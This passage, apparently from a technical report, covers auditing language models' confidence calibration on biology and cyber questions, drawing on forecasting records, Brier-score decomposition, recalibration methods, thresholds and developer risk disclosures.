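Some errors may survive repeated questioning because they are stable. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, points out that a system can return to the same state after every small disturbance even if that state is wrong. To test this, Okutomi took 40 questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered correctly and 40 that it had answered wrongly, all with at least 80% confidence. Three open models then processed the questions with small random disturbances added to the input. Their internal states moved about as much on the questions GPT-4.1-mini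 had answered correctly as on those it had answered wrongly. A smaller check with reworded questions gave a similar result.

This is only indirect evidence about repetition, because Okutomi did not use repeated samples and the confident errors came from GPT-4.1-mini rather than the models whose internal states were measured. Ding's samples provide more direct evidence. When gpt-4.1 gave mostly the same answer to a graduate-level science question across samples, that answer was wrong nearly half the time.

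These findings are compatible because repetition exposes only errors that vary. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time, changes its answer on 30, and gives the same wrong answer every time on 10. Withholding the 30 unstable answers leaves 70, of which 86% are right. If the model instead changes its answer on 10 and repeats the same wrong answer on 30, the same rule leaves 90, of which only 67% are right. Taking more samples would not expose the remaining errors in either case.

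About 36% of Jev's wrong answers on cyber stayed the same under all four rotations. The published ratios imply that about 65% did on biology. Checking for changes under rotation would therefore miss most of Jev's errors on biology, where it was more accurate.

Better models may leave a larger share of errors that are repeated in every run. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had AI agents diagnose the causes of system faults three times each. Agents using a model called Luna solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not all. Switching to a stronger model called Sol cut that share to 7–8%, but the share never solved fell by only 2 to 7 percentage points. If other models improve in the same way, disagreement between runs will reveal a smaller share of the errors that remain.

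An auditor can measure the errors that repeating a question misses by reporting the error rate among answers that never changed, which was 21.3% for Jev on cyber questions. Some of those errors may come from wrong labels, since a model that always answers a mislabelled question correctly will be marked wrong every time.

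## How one-shot answers differ from forecasting records

Repeating a question gives an auditor more answers about the same fact. A forecaster builds a record across many events by stating probabilities before they happen and scoring them afterwards. Some AI systems now have forecasting records close to those of the best human forecasters, but this may not mean that the same models' confidence can be trusted on biology or cyber questions.

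### What a record contains

Every entry in a forecasting record needs a question, a rule for settling it, the date of the forecast, the probability and the eventual outcome. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the rule names the source that determines whether the answer is yes or no. Without a rule, people can argue afterwards about what happened. The date is needed to tell how much the forecaster could already have known.

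Only a set of forecasts can be calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses the example of a weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance. A single day is either wet or dry, so only a set of days with that forecast can match it, when about 30% of them are wet. A single outcome can disprove a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives 200 events a probability of 0.9 and 178 of them happen. The observed rate is 0.89, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 0.93. The record is compatible with good calibration or mild overconfidence, but a true rate of 0.8 is very unlikely.

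A single answer given with 0.9 confidence can hardly show whether that confidence is justified. If the answer is right, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's accuracy at that confidence level runs from 0.21 to 1, and if it is wrong, even a calibrated model would be wrong one time in ten. A user with only one answer therefore has to rely on the model's record on other questions, and on a judgement that those questions were similar to this one.

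### Five differences from a benchmark run

The answer to a benchmark question already exists, so a specialist can sometimes be 99% sure of it. Low confidence on a benchmark such as WMDP therefore usually means that the model lacks knowledge. But nobody yet knows the result of next month's election, so a forecast of 60% may be the best anyone could do.

Forecasters also get feedback. Dawid points out that a weather forecaster makes forecasts day by day, rather than writing them all down on 31 December for the coming year. Each day's forecast draws on everything that has happened so far, including the outcomes of earlier forecasts. A benchmark run is more like writing all the forecasts in advance. Jev answered each question in a separate call and was never told whether its answers were right.

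A forecaster can update a forecast, for example by giving an event a probability of 0.6 a month ahead, 0.8 a week ahead and 0.99 the day before. These three forecasts share one outcome, and the last was much easier to make than the first. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), AI agents forecast each of 230 events four times on every forecast date, so the forecasts greatly outnumber the events. As with identical repeats, the auditor should treat all forecasts of one event as a group.

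Because forecasters update their predictions, an auditor should also compare them at the same length of time before the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. They could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

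Forecasters can often choose their questions, whereas every model in a benchmark run gets the same list. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, one bot answered only 51 of 297 questions and would have placed in the top five by average score. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so a bot that skips questions loses the chance to earn points on them. Dawid allows the auditor to test any selection of forecasts, as long as the choice uses only information available before the outcomes. An auditor who chose after seeing the outcomes could make any forecaster look bad by picking only the failures.

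Leaked answers are a problem for both one-shot tests and forecasting records, but the leaks happen in different ways. Benchmark answers may be in a model's training data. Metaculus (2026) argues that its questions are resistant to this because nobody knows the answers yet. Researchers who don't want to wait can ask about past events as if from an earlier date, but then a web search may return articles published after that date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* limits agents to information published before the forecast date. That date must also fall after the models' training cutoffs, because no search filter can remove what a model has already learned.

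A forecaster can also copy other people's probabilities. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 results in which the top language model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it saw the crowd's forecast. To prevent copying, Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score combines several things an auditor may want to know separately. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities, and group the $N$ forecasts by probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of its events happen. Across all groups, the share is $\bar{y}$. Then

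$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the event rate differs between groups, which *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) interprets as the information in the forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

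The table compares four forecasters on 200 events, of which 100 happen. The second forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 0.9, and 80 of those happen. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.1, and 20 of those happen. The third sorts the events the same way but gives the two groups probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
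| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Always certain and always wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Although slightly overconfident, the second forecaster is much more informative than the first, who is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which means that it beats a constant forecast of the average rate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction. A forecaster who is always exactly wrong, as in the last row, therefore gets the highest possible resolution, and the error appears in the reliability term instead.

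The decomposition also works for one-shot answers if the "event" is that the answer is right. Jev's uncertainty term is 0.220, so its Brier score of 0.161 means its resolution exceeded its reliability term by about 0.059. The split is approximate if the auditor groups slightly different confidence figures in the same bin.

Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable because they depend partly on how uncertain the events are. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 0.1 scores 0.09. That is better than the 0.096 that *Foresight Arena* lists for superforecasters in 2024, but it takes no skill beyond knowing the average rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model's score with that of a forecast that always gives the average rate.

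### What long-run calibration proves

Dawid proved that coherent forecasters believe with certainty that they will be well calibrated in the long run. Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and change only as they learn new facts. The theorem concerns only what these forecasters believe, so it does not guarantee that their forecasts will match reality.

Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature they think the actual temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall below, and over many days the actual temperature is higher 80% of the time. Most people would conclude that the forecaster is biased, but a coherent forecaster has to treat the run as a coincidence, however long it gets. A model whose probabilities are consistent with one another can be badly calibrated in the same way, and the only way to find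 out is to check those probabilities against outcomes.

No fixed method can guarantee calibration. An opponent who knows the method and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so that rain always follows low forecasts and never follows high ones. Oakes proved the corresponding result for Dawid's forecasters in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985).

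Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who chooses some forecasts at random can bring stated and observed rates as close together as desired on any sequence of events. Even an opponent who controls the weather can't prevent this, because the opponent must choose the weather without knowing which forecast will be drawn.

A later version of the method, by Foster, needs no information about the weather except whether it rained after earlier forecasts. The forecaster picks from a grid of probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 and tracks how often it rained after each. If one of these probabilities has so far matched how often it rained after that forecast, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise the forecaster chooses randomly between two neighbouring values, one that has been too low and one that has been too high.

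*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) applies this method to hourly rain data from Pittsburgh. After about 2,000 forecasts, the method predicted 0.35 every time, close to the overall rain rate of about 0.37. Its calibration was nearly perfect, but the forecasts could not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. At that rain rate, the constant forecast has a Brier score of about 0.23, almost all of it from the uncertainty term.

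Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is the right test of expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. Dawid's theorem suggests also testing calibration on selections made in advance, such as the hours that follow a rainy hour, because a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on every such selection. It presumably rains in far more than 35% of those hours, so the constant 35% forecast would fail. Checking calibration by category, as described earlier, applies the same idea to a model's answers.

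A model can't use Foster and Vohra's method during a benchmark run because it is never shown the outcomes. But a developer could get a similar result in advance by training the model to report its average accuracy on similar questions.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

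The difference between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. A high p-value doesn't prove that the two are equal, and the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

Metaculus compared bots and people on the same 99 questions in spring 2026. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, with an interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

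*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches because they are less stringent than direct contests.

Many of these records belong to systems that do much more than ask a model once. Cassi's software generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A single model tends to do worse. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, compared with 0.076 for a recalibrated forecast from an outside source. Combining the two improved on the outside forecast by only about 3%.

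These results also measure accuracy, not calibration by itself. *Tetlock Among the Machines* lists occasional overconfidence among the remaining flaws of AI agents.

A good overall forecasting record can also hide poor performance in one category. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics this year. Some experts reply that AI capabilities are correlated, so these misses may amount to one large error instead of many separate ones. Around 2025, AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions about how likely one event is if another happens.

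### Does forecasting calibration carry over to biology and cyber?

No one appears to have directly tested whether models that are well calibrated as forecasters are also well calibrated on biology or cyber questions. In 2022, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* left this kind of transfer to future work, naming biology and forecasting as areas to try.

Research on other subjects suggests that calibration doesn't transfer reliably from one kind of question to another. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Models trained only on trivia questions were often poorly calibrated on other kinds of question, and were mostly underconfident. Training on more varied questions improved calibration on school maths problems but made the model overconfident on them, so the direction of the error can also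 change.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests Jev on political science data, makes a similar point about the company's training for calibrated decisions. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so probabilities that are calibrated on one set of texts may not be on another.

Forecasting may also be a special case because forecasters can often start from how frequently similar events have happened and then adjust. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That habit can keep a forecaster calibrated without much specialist knowledge, but it doesn't help decide which of four statements about a virus is true.

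Some causes of miscalibration may still affect both tasks. A model that learned in post-training to sound certain might be overconfident everywhere, so a bad forecasting record would be a reason to check its biology answers closely. A good record would be weaker evidence, because it could depend on search tools, combined forecasts or average rates that are missing when a user asks one question.

An auditor could test this by giving the same models forecasting questions and WMDP questions, measuring confidence the same way on both, and comparing the signed gaps. The test would need many models, because with 15 models and a correlation of 0.5 between the two gaps, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0 to 0.8. The auditor would also have to allow for accuracy, since more capable models may do better on both sets.

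### Scalable Delphi

The closest evidence from cybersecurity concerns a different task, estimating how often other AI agents succeed. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning, and revise their estimates. In their version, one language model plays all five experts, including a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst, as well as the mediator who writes the summary.

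To test accuracy, the researchers hid one agent's success rate on a cyber benchmark, gave the panel the other results with descriptions of the agents, and averaged the panel's five estimates from a single round. Cybench consists of hacking exercises. In CyberGym, agents demonstrate known software vulnerabilities, and in BountyBench, they find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

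| Benchmark | Agents | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error of guessing the other agents' average | ECE, GPT-5.1 | ECE, Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Here ECE compares predicted success rates with actual ones, not confidence with right answers. On BountyBench and Cybench, the ECE values are no larger than sampling error could produce for a perfectly calibrated panel. On CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks per agent, sampling error would rarely produce an ECE above 0.6. The panels' values were higher, so the panels were slightly but detectably miscalibrated.

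GPT-5.1's pooled Brier score of 0.129 breaks down into 0.006 for reliability, minus 0.040 for resolution, plus 0.163 for uncertainty. Distinguishing between agents therefore lowered the panel's score much more than miscalibration raised it. CyberGym supplies 95% of the task results behind these figures, so they are weak evidence about the other two benchmarks. The panel gave one rate for all of an agent's tasks, so its resolution doesn't reflect any ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

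Most of the panels' accuracy came from knowing which agents they were judging. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and results fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. The correlation can be negative because hiding a strong agent's score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess lower for strong agents than for weak ones.

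An early version of Cybench predates both models' training cutoffs, so memorised results could also explain the accuracy. But when the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without any other information, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, several times larger than in the main test. For agents whose results appeared after the cutoffs, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

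These estimates don't show that either model would be calibrated about its own answers to cyber questions. The panels saw a table of many comparable results before estimating, while the coding models that overestimated their own success usually had no such table. The panelists were also less reliable about their own uncertainty. Each gave a plausible range with its estimate, but the true rate fell inside that range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

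Lorenz and Fritz also repeated studies in which human experts had estimated quantities that nobody can observe directly. In one, experts judged how likely an attacker is to develop working malware with help from increasingly capable models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points. Agreement with one panel is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because the two panels could not both be right.

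Model panels and human experts estimated ten quantities in a ransomware scenario. The models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their counts were not always. For the most capable AI assistance, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 27 from GPT-5.1, 30 from the human experts and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1.

One question showed a weakness of using a single model for the whole panel. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000 as the average ransom, but four of the five personas in each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The one Claude persona that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the group's summary. Clearer wording fixed the problem for both models.

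Discussion can bring a panel's estimates closer together without making them accurate. Across the ransomware questions, discussion reduced the average difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 points, while the difference between the two models hardly changed. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round estimates and from disagreement between models, not from the final spread.

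## Acting on the results and reporting them

The simplest way to act on a confidence audit is to accept only answers above a confidence threshold, but a threshold that works in one category may let through too many errors in another.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

Suppose an operator tests Jev on WMDP's biology questions, finds that 3.9% of the answers with confidence at or above 0.9 are wrong, and considers that error rate tolerable. Every 10,000 accepted biology answers will contain about 390 errors (95% interval about 280 to 540). If the operator keeps the same threshold for cyber questions, every 10,000 accepted answers will contain about 750 errors (95% interval about 550 to 1,000).

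Jev's confidence passes the threshold less often in cyber, so it takes about 36,000 cyber questions to collect 10,000 accepted answers, compared with 15,000 biology questions. For every 10,000 questions asked, Jev gives about 260 wrong answers that pass the threshold in biology and 210 in cyber. Cyber has the higher error rate among accepted answers, which is the relevant measure for someone relying on one of those answers. The total number of errors, which is slightly lower in cyber, matters more to someone who has to clean them all up.

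A stricter confidence threshold does not always solve the problem. *VX-One* (2026) describes a model that sorts network activity into normal traffic and types of attack. One dataset contained attacks of a type missing from the model's training data. On that dataset, even with a threshold of 0.99, the model withheld only 17.8% of its answers on average, and it usually labelled the attacks as normal traffic with almost total confidence. *VX-One* concludes that such a model needs recalibration on relevant data, not a higher threshold.

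### Withholding the least confident answers

An operator can defer by withholding a fixed share of the answers, starting with the least confident, instead of setting a threshold. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares withheld 40% of Jev's answers in each question set. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Question set | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, 60% kept | Accuracy, 40% withheld | Share of errors withheld |
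|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 85.2% | 97.1% | 67% | 88% |
| WMDP-Chem | 73.0% | 89.8% | 48% | 77% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 63.4% | 78.9% | 40% | 65% |
| SeqQA | 61.8% | 82.5% | 31% | 73% |
| LitQA2 | 40.2% | 47.9% | 29% | 48% |
| DbQA | 39.8% | 46.8% | 29% | 47% |

Withholding 40% of answers at random would catch 40% of the errors. Compared with that baseline, Jev's confidence was very useful in biology and of little use on LitQA2 and DbQA. Withholding a fixed share of answers transfers between domains no better than applying a fixed confidence threshold, since 2.9% of the answers kept were wrong in biology and 21.1% were wrong in cyber.

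The withheld questions still need answers, but sending them to a specialist or a stronger model raises overall accuracy only if the recipient gets more than 67% of them right in biology, or more than 40% in cyber. A specialist who got 90% right would bring overall accuracy to 94% in biology and 83% in cyber. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares did not test a stronger model in this role.

A generative model can itself decide when to withhold an answer. Okutomi asked gpt-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subjects. When it had to answer them all, it got 63.9% right and 21.1% wrong with high confidence (a cut-off of 0.8). When the prompt allowed it to abstain, it got only 2.8% wrong with high confidence. But it then answered only 42.7% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell by half, to 31.8%. A different prompt, which also told the model to check itself before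 deciding, reduced its squared error by 0.101 in medical epidemiology but increased it by 0.064 on technical standards.

### Recalibrating each category

Recalibration adjusts the confidence figures so that a given threshold means roughly the same thing in every category. As explained earlier, a rule that uses only the confidence figure can't do this, so each category needs its own correction.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) work through an example with Laya, an open model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option. They divided 1,065 questions, many about customer support, into four groups by question type and number of options. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five.

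An auditor who has only the published probabilities can still apply a temperature $T$ to them. The new probability of option $j$ is

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and one below 1 raises it. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 lowers the top one to 0.64.

Khan and Misri fitted each temperature on four-fifths of the questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had held out every question once. In a harder test, they fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question sources and applied them to the seventh.

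| Correction | Pooled ECE | Average ECE of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.173 | 0.210 |
| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| One temperature per group, tested on a new source | 0.037 | 0.099 |

The single temperature of 2.43 was a poor compromise, because the 12-option questions needed 4.20 and those with three to five options needed 0.75. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so the size of the improvement may be different on real ones.

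A temperature is a single number, so fitting it takes few labelled answers. Ten per group brought the average ECE down to 0.089, and 320 per group to 0.078. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,x+b)}}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Platt scaling overtook the temperature at about 40 labelled answers per group and reached an ECE of 0.046 with 320.

Checking a correction takes many more labels than fitting it. With ten answers at a confidence of 0.80, the signed gap has a margin of error of 0.25. The 32 questions in CloningScenarios could therefore be used to fit a temperature for Jev, but not to show that the correction worked.

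Rounding causes a further problem because an option whose probability is reported as 0.00 stays at zero at any temperature, so the auditor has to replace the zero with some small number. Jev reports only two decimals. Even in Khan and Misri's data, which had four, the choice of replacement changed the temperature for 12-option questions from 4.20 to 2.25, although calibration after the correction hardly changed.

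Separate thresholds can work as well as recalibration. Khan and Misri aimed for a 10% error rate among accepted answers and compared three rules.

| Rule | Answers accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, recalibrated confidence | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A threshold per group, original confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. Even so, neither of the better rules met the target reliably. Over ten random splits of the data, the recalibrated threshold missed it every time and the separate thresholds missed it six times.

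### When the questions or the model change

A correction fitted on one kind of question can make confidence estimates worse on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with language models acting as judges, which estimated the probability that another model's answer was right. The answers came from eight areas, including maths, programming and reading comprehension. With eight small open judges, Platt scaling fitted on one area worsened the Brier score on another in 34% of 448 cases. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area worsened it in 9%. Part of that difference comes from using temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling, because a temperature fitted on the old area worsened the score in only 13% of cases.

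Corrections borrowed from another area may be riskier for stronger models, whose original confidence needs less correcting. With four larger open judges, borrowed Platt scaling did harm in 55% of cases. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new area lowered it by the same amount. Sonnet was the only frontier model tested, so its result is weak evidence about other frontier models.

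Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new kind of question without labels or further assumptions. Suppose all the new answers look identical, and either 25% or 75% are right. Without labels, the method has to give the same confidence in both cases, so its confidence is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A small number of labels may be enough in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration.

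New versions of a model need new corrections too. Khan and Misri examined 33 versions of Laya and related models, 30 of which they had trained. The original Laya needed a temperature of 4.20 on 12-option questions, but 30 of the 33 versions needed one between 0.8 and 1.25, which is almost no correction. For one answer, the original's correction lowered a confidence of 0.952 to 0.535. Applying the same correction to an already calibrated version would make it severely underconfident.

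A model's version can change without the customer noticing. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares requested Jev under the name "jev-latest" and recorded that this name referred to version 1.13.0 throughout their audit. Software that uses the same name may later get a different version and still apply the old threshold. Operators should log the version with every answer and repeat the audit when the version changes.

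### Deciding whether a correction helped

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, treat repairing confidence, deciding whether to adopt the repair, and looking for remaining errors as separate tasks. They divide the expected Brier score into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = N + I + M$$

$N$ is noise that no available information can remove. $I$ comes from differences in accuracy among answers with the same confidence. $M$ is the calibration error, like the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, and is the only part that rescaling the confidence can reduce.

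In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 but gets 80% right, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Rescaling the confidence to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and the ECE to zero. If the questions that cause this confusion are recognisable, all of the remaining 0.16 is $I$, because a user could predict every error from the question.

Dey and colleagues correct a model's confidence on new, unlabelled questions by training a second model, called a probe, to predict whether answers are right, and using its predictions in place of labels. In six tests on two small open models, this lowered the squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a correction fitted on labelled answers to the old questions. If the probe's errors don't average out at each confidence level, the corrected confidence will be wrong too. On harder maths problems, refitting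 the correction lowered a Llama model's error overall but raised it in prealgebra.

A new set of labelled questions can then show whether to adopt the repair. For each question $j$, let $D_j$ be the squared error with the repair minus the squared error without it, and let $B$ be the largest size this difference could have. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets a fraction $s$ of it on the repair at each question, which leaves

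$$E = \prod_j \left(1 - \frac{s\,D_j}{B}\right)$$

If the repair does not lower the error on average, the expected value of $E$ is at most 1, so $E$ has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. An auditor who adopts a repair only when $E$ reaches 20 therefore limits the risk of adopting a useless one to 5%. With $s = 0.5$ and an improvement of a tenth of $B$ on every question, $E$ grows by 5% per question and passes 20 after 62 questions. Real improvements are uneven and usually take more questions. Dey and colleagues average $E$ over several values of $s$ and raise the threshold in proportion to the number of repairs they compare.

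Their last step tests whether the remaining errors are related to features of the questions. It can detect only relationships with features the auditor supplies, so finding none does not prove that the errors are random.

Recalibration can also make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests, changing the correction lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a threshold of 0.9, the share of accepted answers fell from 73.0% to zero. In Afrin and Shihab's study, Platt scaling pushed many scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5, which cut accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728. An operator who recalibrates a model should choose the threshold again.

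### What developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI assess biology and cyber separately, based on what their models can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic based that judgement partly on weaknesses it had also found in Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

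OpenAI assigns its models named risk levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry.

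Anthropic has also assessed calibration qualitatively. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its assessment of an exercise in which teams worked on scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Calibration about novelty differs from calibration on questions with known answers. To measure it, an auditor could ask the model for the probability that each idea is new and have specialists search the literature.

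Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview also drew on testing that found the model poorly calibrated. Outsiders could use signed gaps on the relevant questions to see whether later models still have that weakness.

### Why good calibration does not show that a model is safe

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 95% of the time could help an attacker far more than a perfectly calibrated model that is right 30% of the time. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra concerns what the model can do, so a low ECE would be no reason to lower the rating.

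Calibration also doesn't measure what a model will agree to do. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards, and better confidence figures would not change that rate.

Attackers can also set aside uncertain answers. Of the 60% of biology answers that Jev was most confident about, 97.1% were right, and anyone with access to the probabilities can select them. Calibration scores give every error the same weight, whether it concerns a minor fact or a step that could injure someone. Dey and colleagues state that neither low calibration error nor an audit that finds no remaining problems establishes safety for high-stakes use. A safety assessment needs separate evidence about capability, refusals and safeguards.

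### A checklist for judging a report

Khan and Misri provide a ten-point checklist for operators about to use a threshold. It includes computing pooled and per-group ECE with the same bins and comparing each group with its noise floor. The error rate among accepted answers must stay within the target in every group, and a group that fails should go to review.

Readers of a published audit need more detail because they did not run it and may want to use it for a different decision. For example, an operator choosing a threshold needs the confident-error rate on questions like those the software will receive, while an evaluator judging whether a model could help with a weapon needs the model's accuracy and signed gap on hard specialist questions. The table lists what to look for and applies that list to the Jev audit.

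| Item | What a report should state | What the Jev audit gives |
|---|---|---|
| Source of confidence | Token probabilities, a stated percentage, agreement among samples or a vendor's field, and whether it came before or after the answer | The top probability, with an explanation of the vendor's field |
| Model version | Exact version, dates and settings | Version 1.13.0, 19 and 20 September 2026 |
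| Refusals | The number of refusals and missing answers, and how the auditor scored them | Jev cannot refuse; one of 6,021 calls failed and was left out |
| Counts | Questions and confident answers in each category | Questions for all ten sets, confident answers for three |
| Signed gaps | Mean confidence minus accuracy in each category | None, though readers can compute them from the released records |
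| Confident errors | The error rate above a stated threshold in each category | Rates at 0.9 for all ten sets |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each figure, and a noise floor for each ECE | Intervals for accuracy, confident errors and the pooled ECE and AUROC, but not for each set's ECE |
| Repeats | How often answers change when the auditor repeats the question or reorders the options | Both tests, for WMDP's biology and cyber questions |
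| Decision | The decision the figures are meant to support, and the cost of each kind of error | A general test of reliability, with no specific decision |
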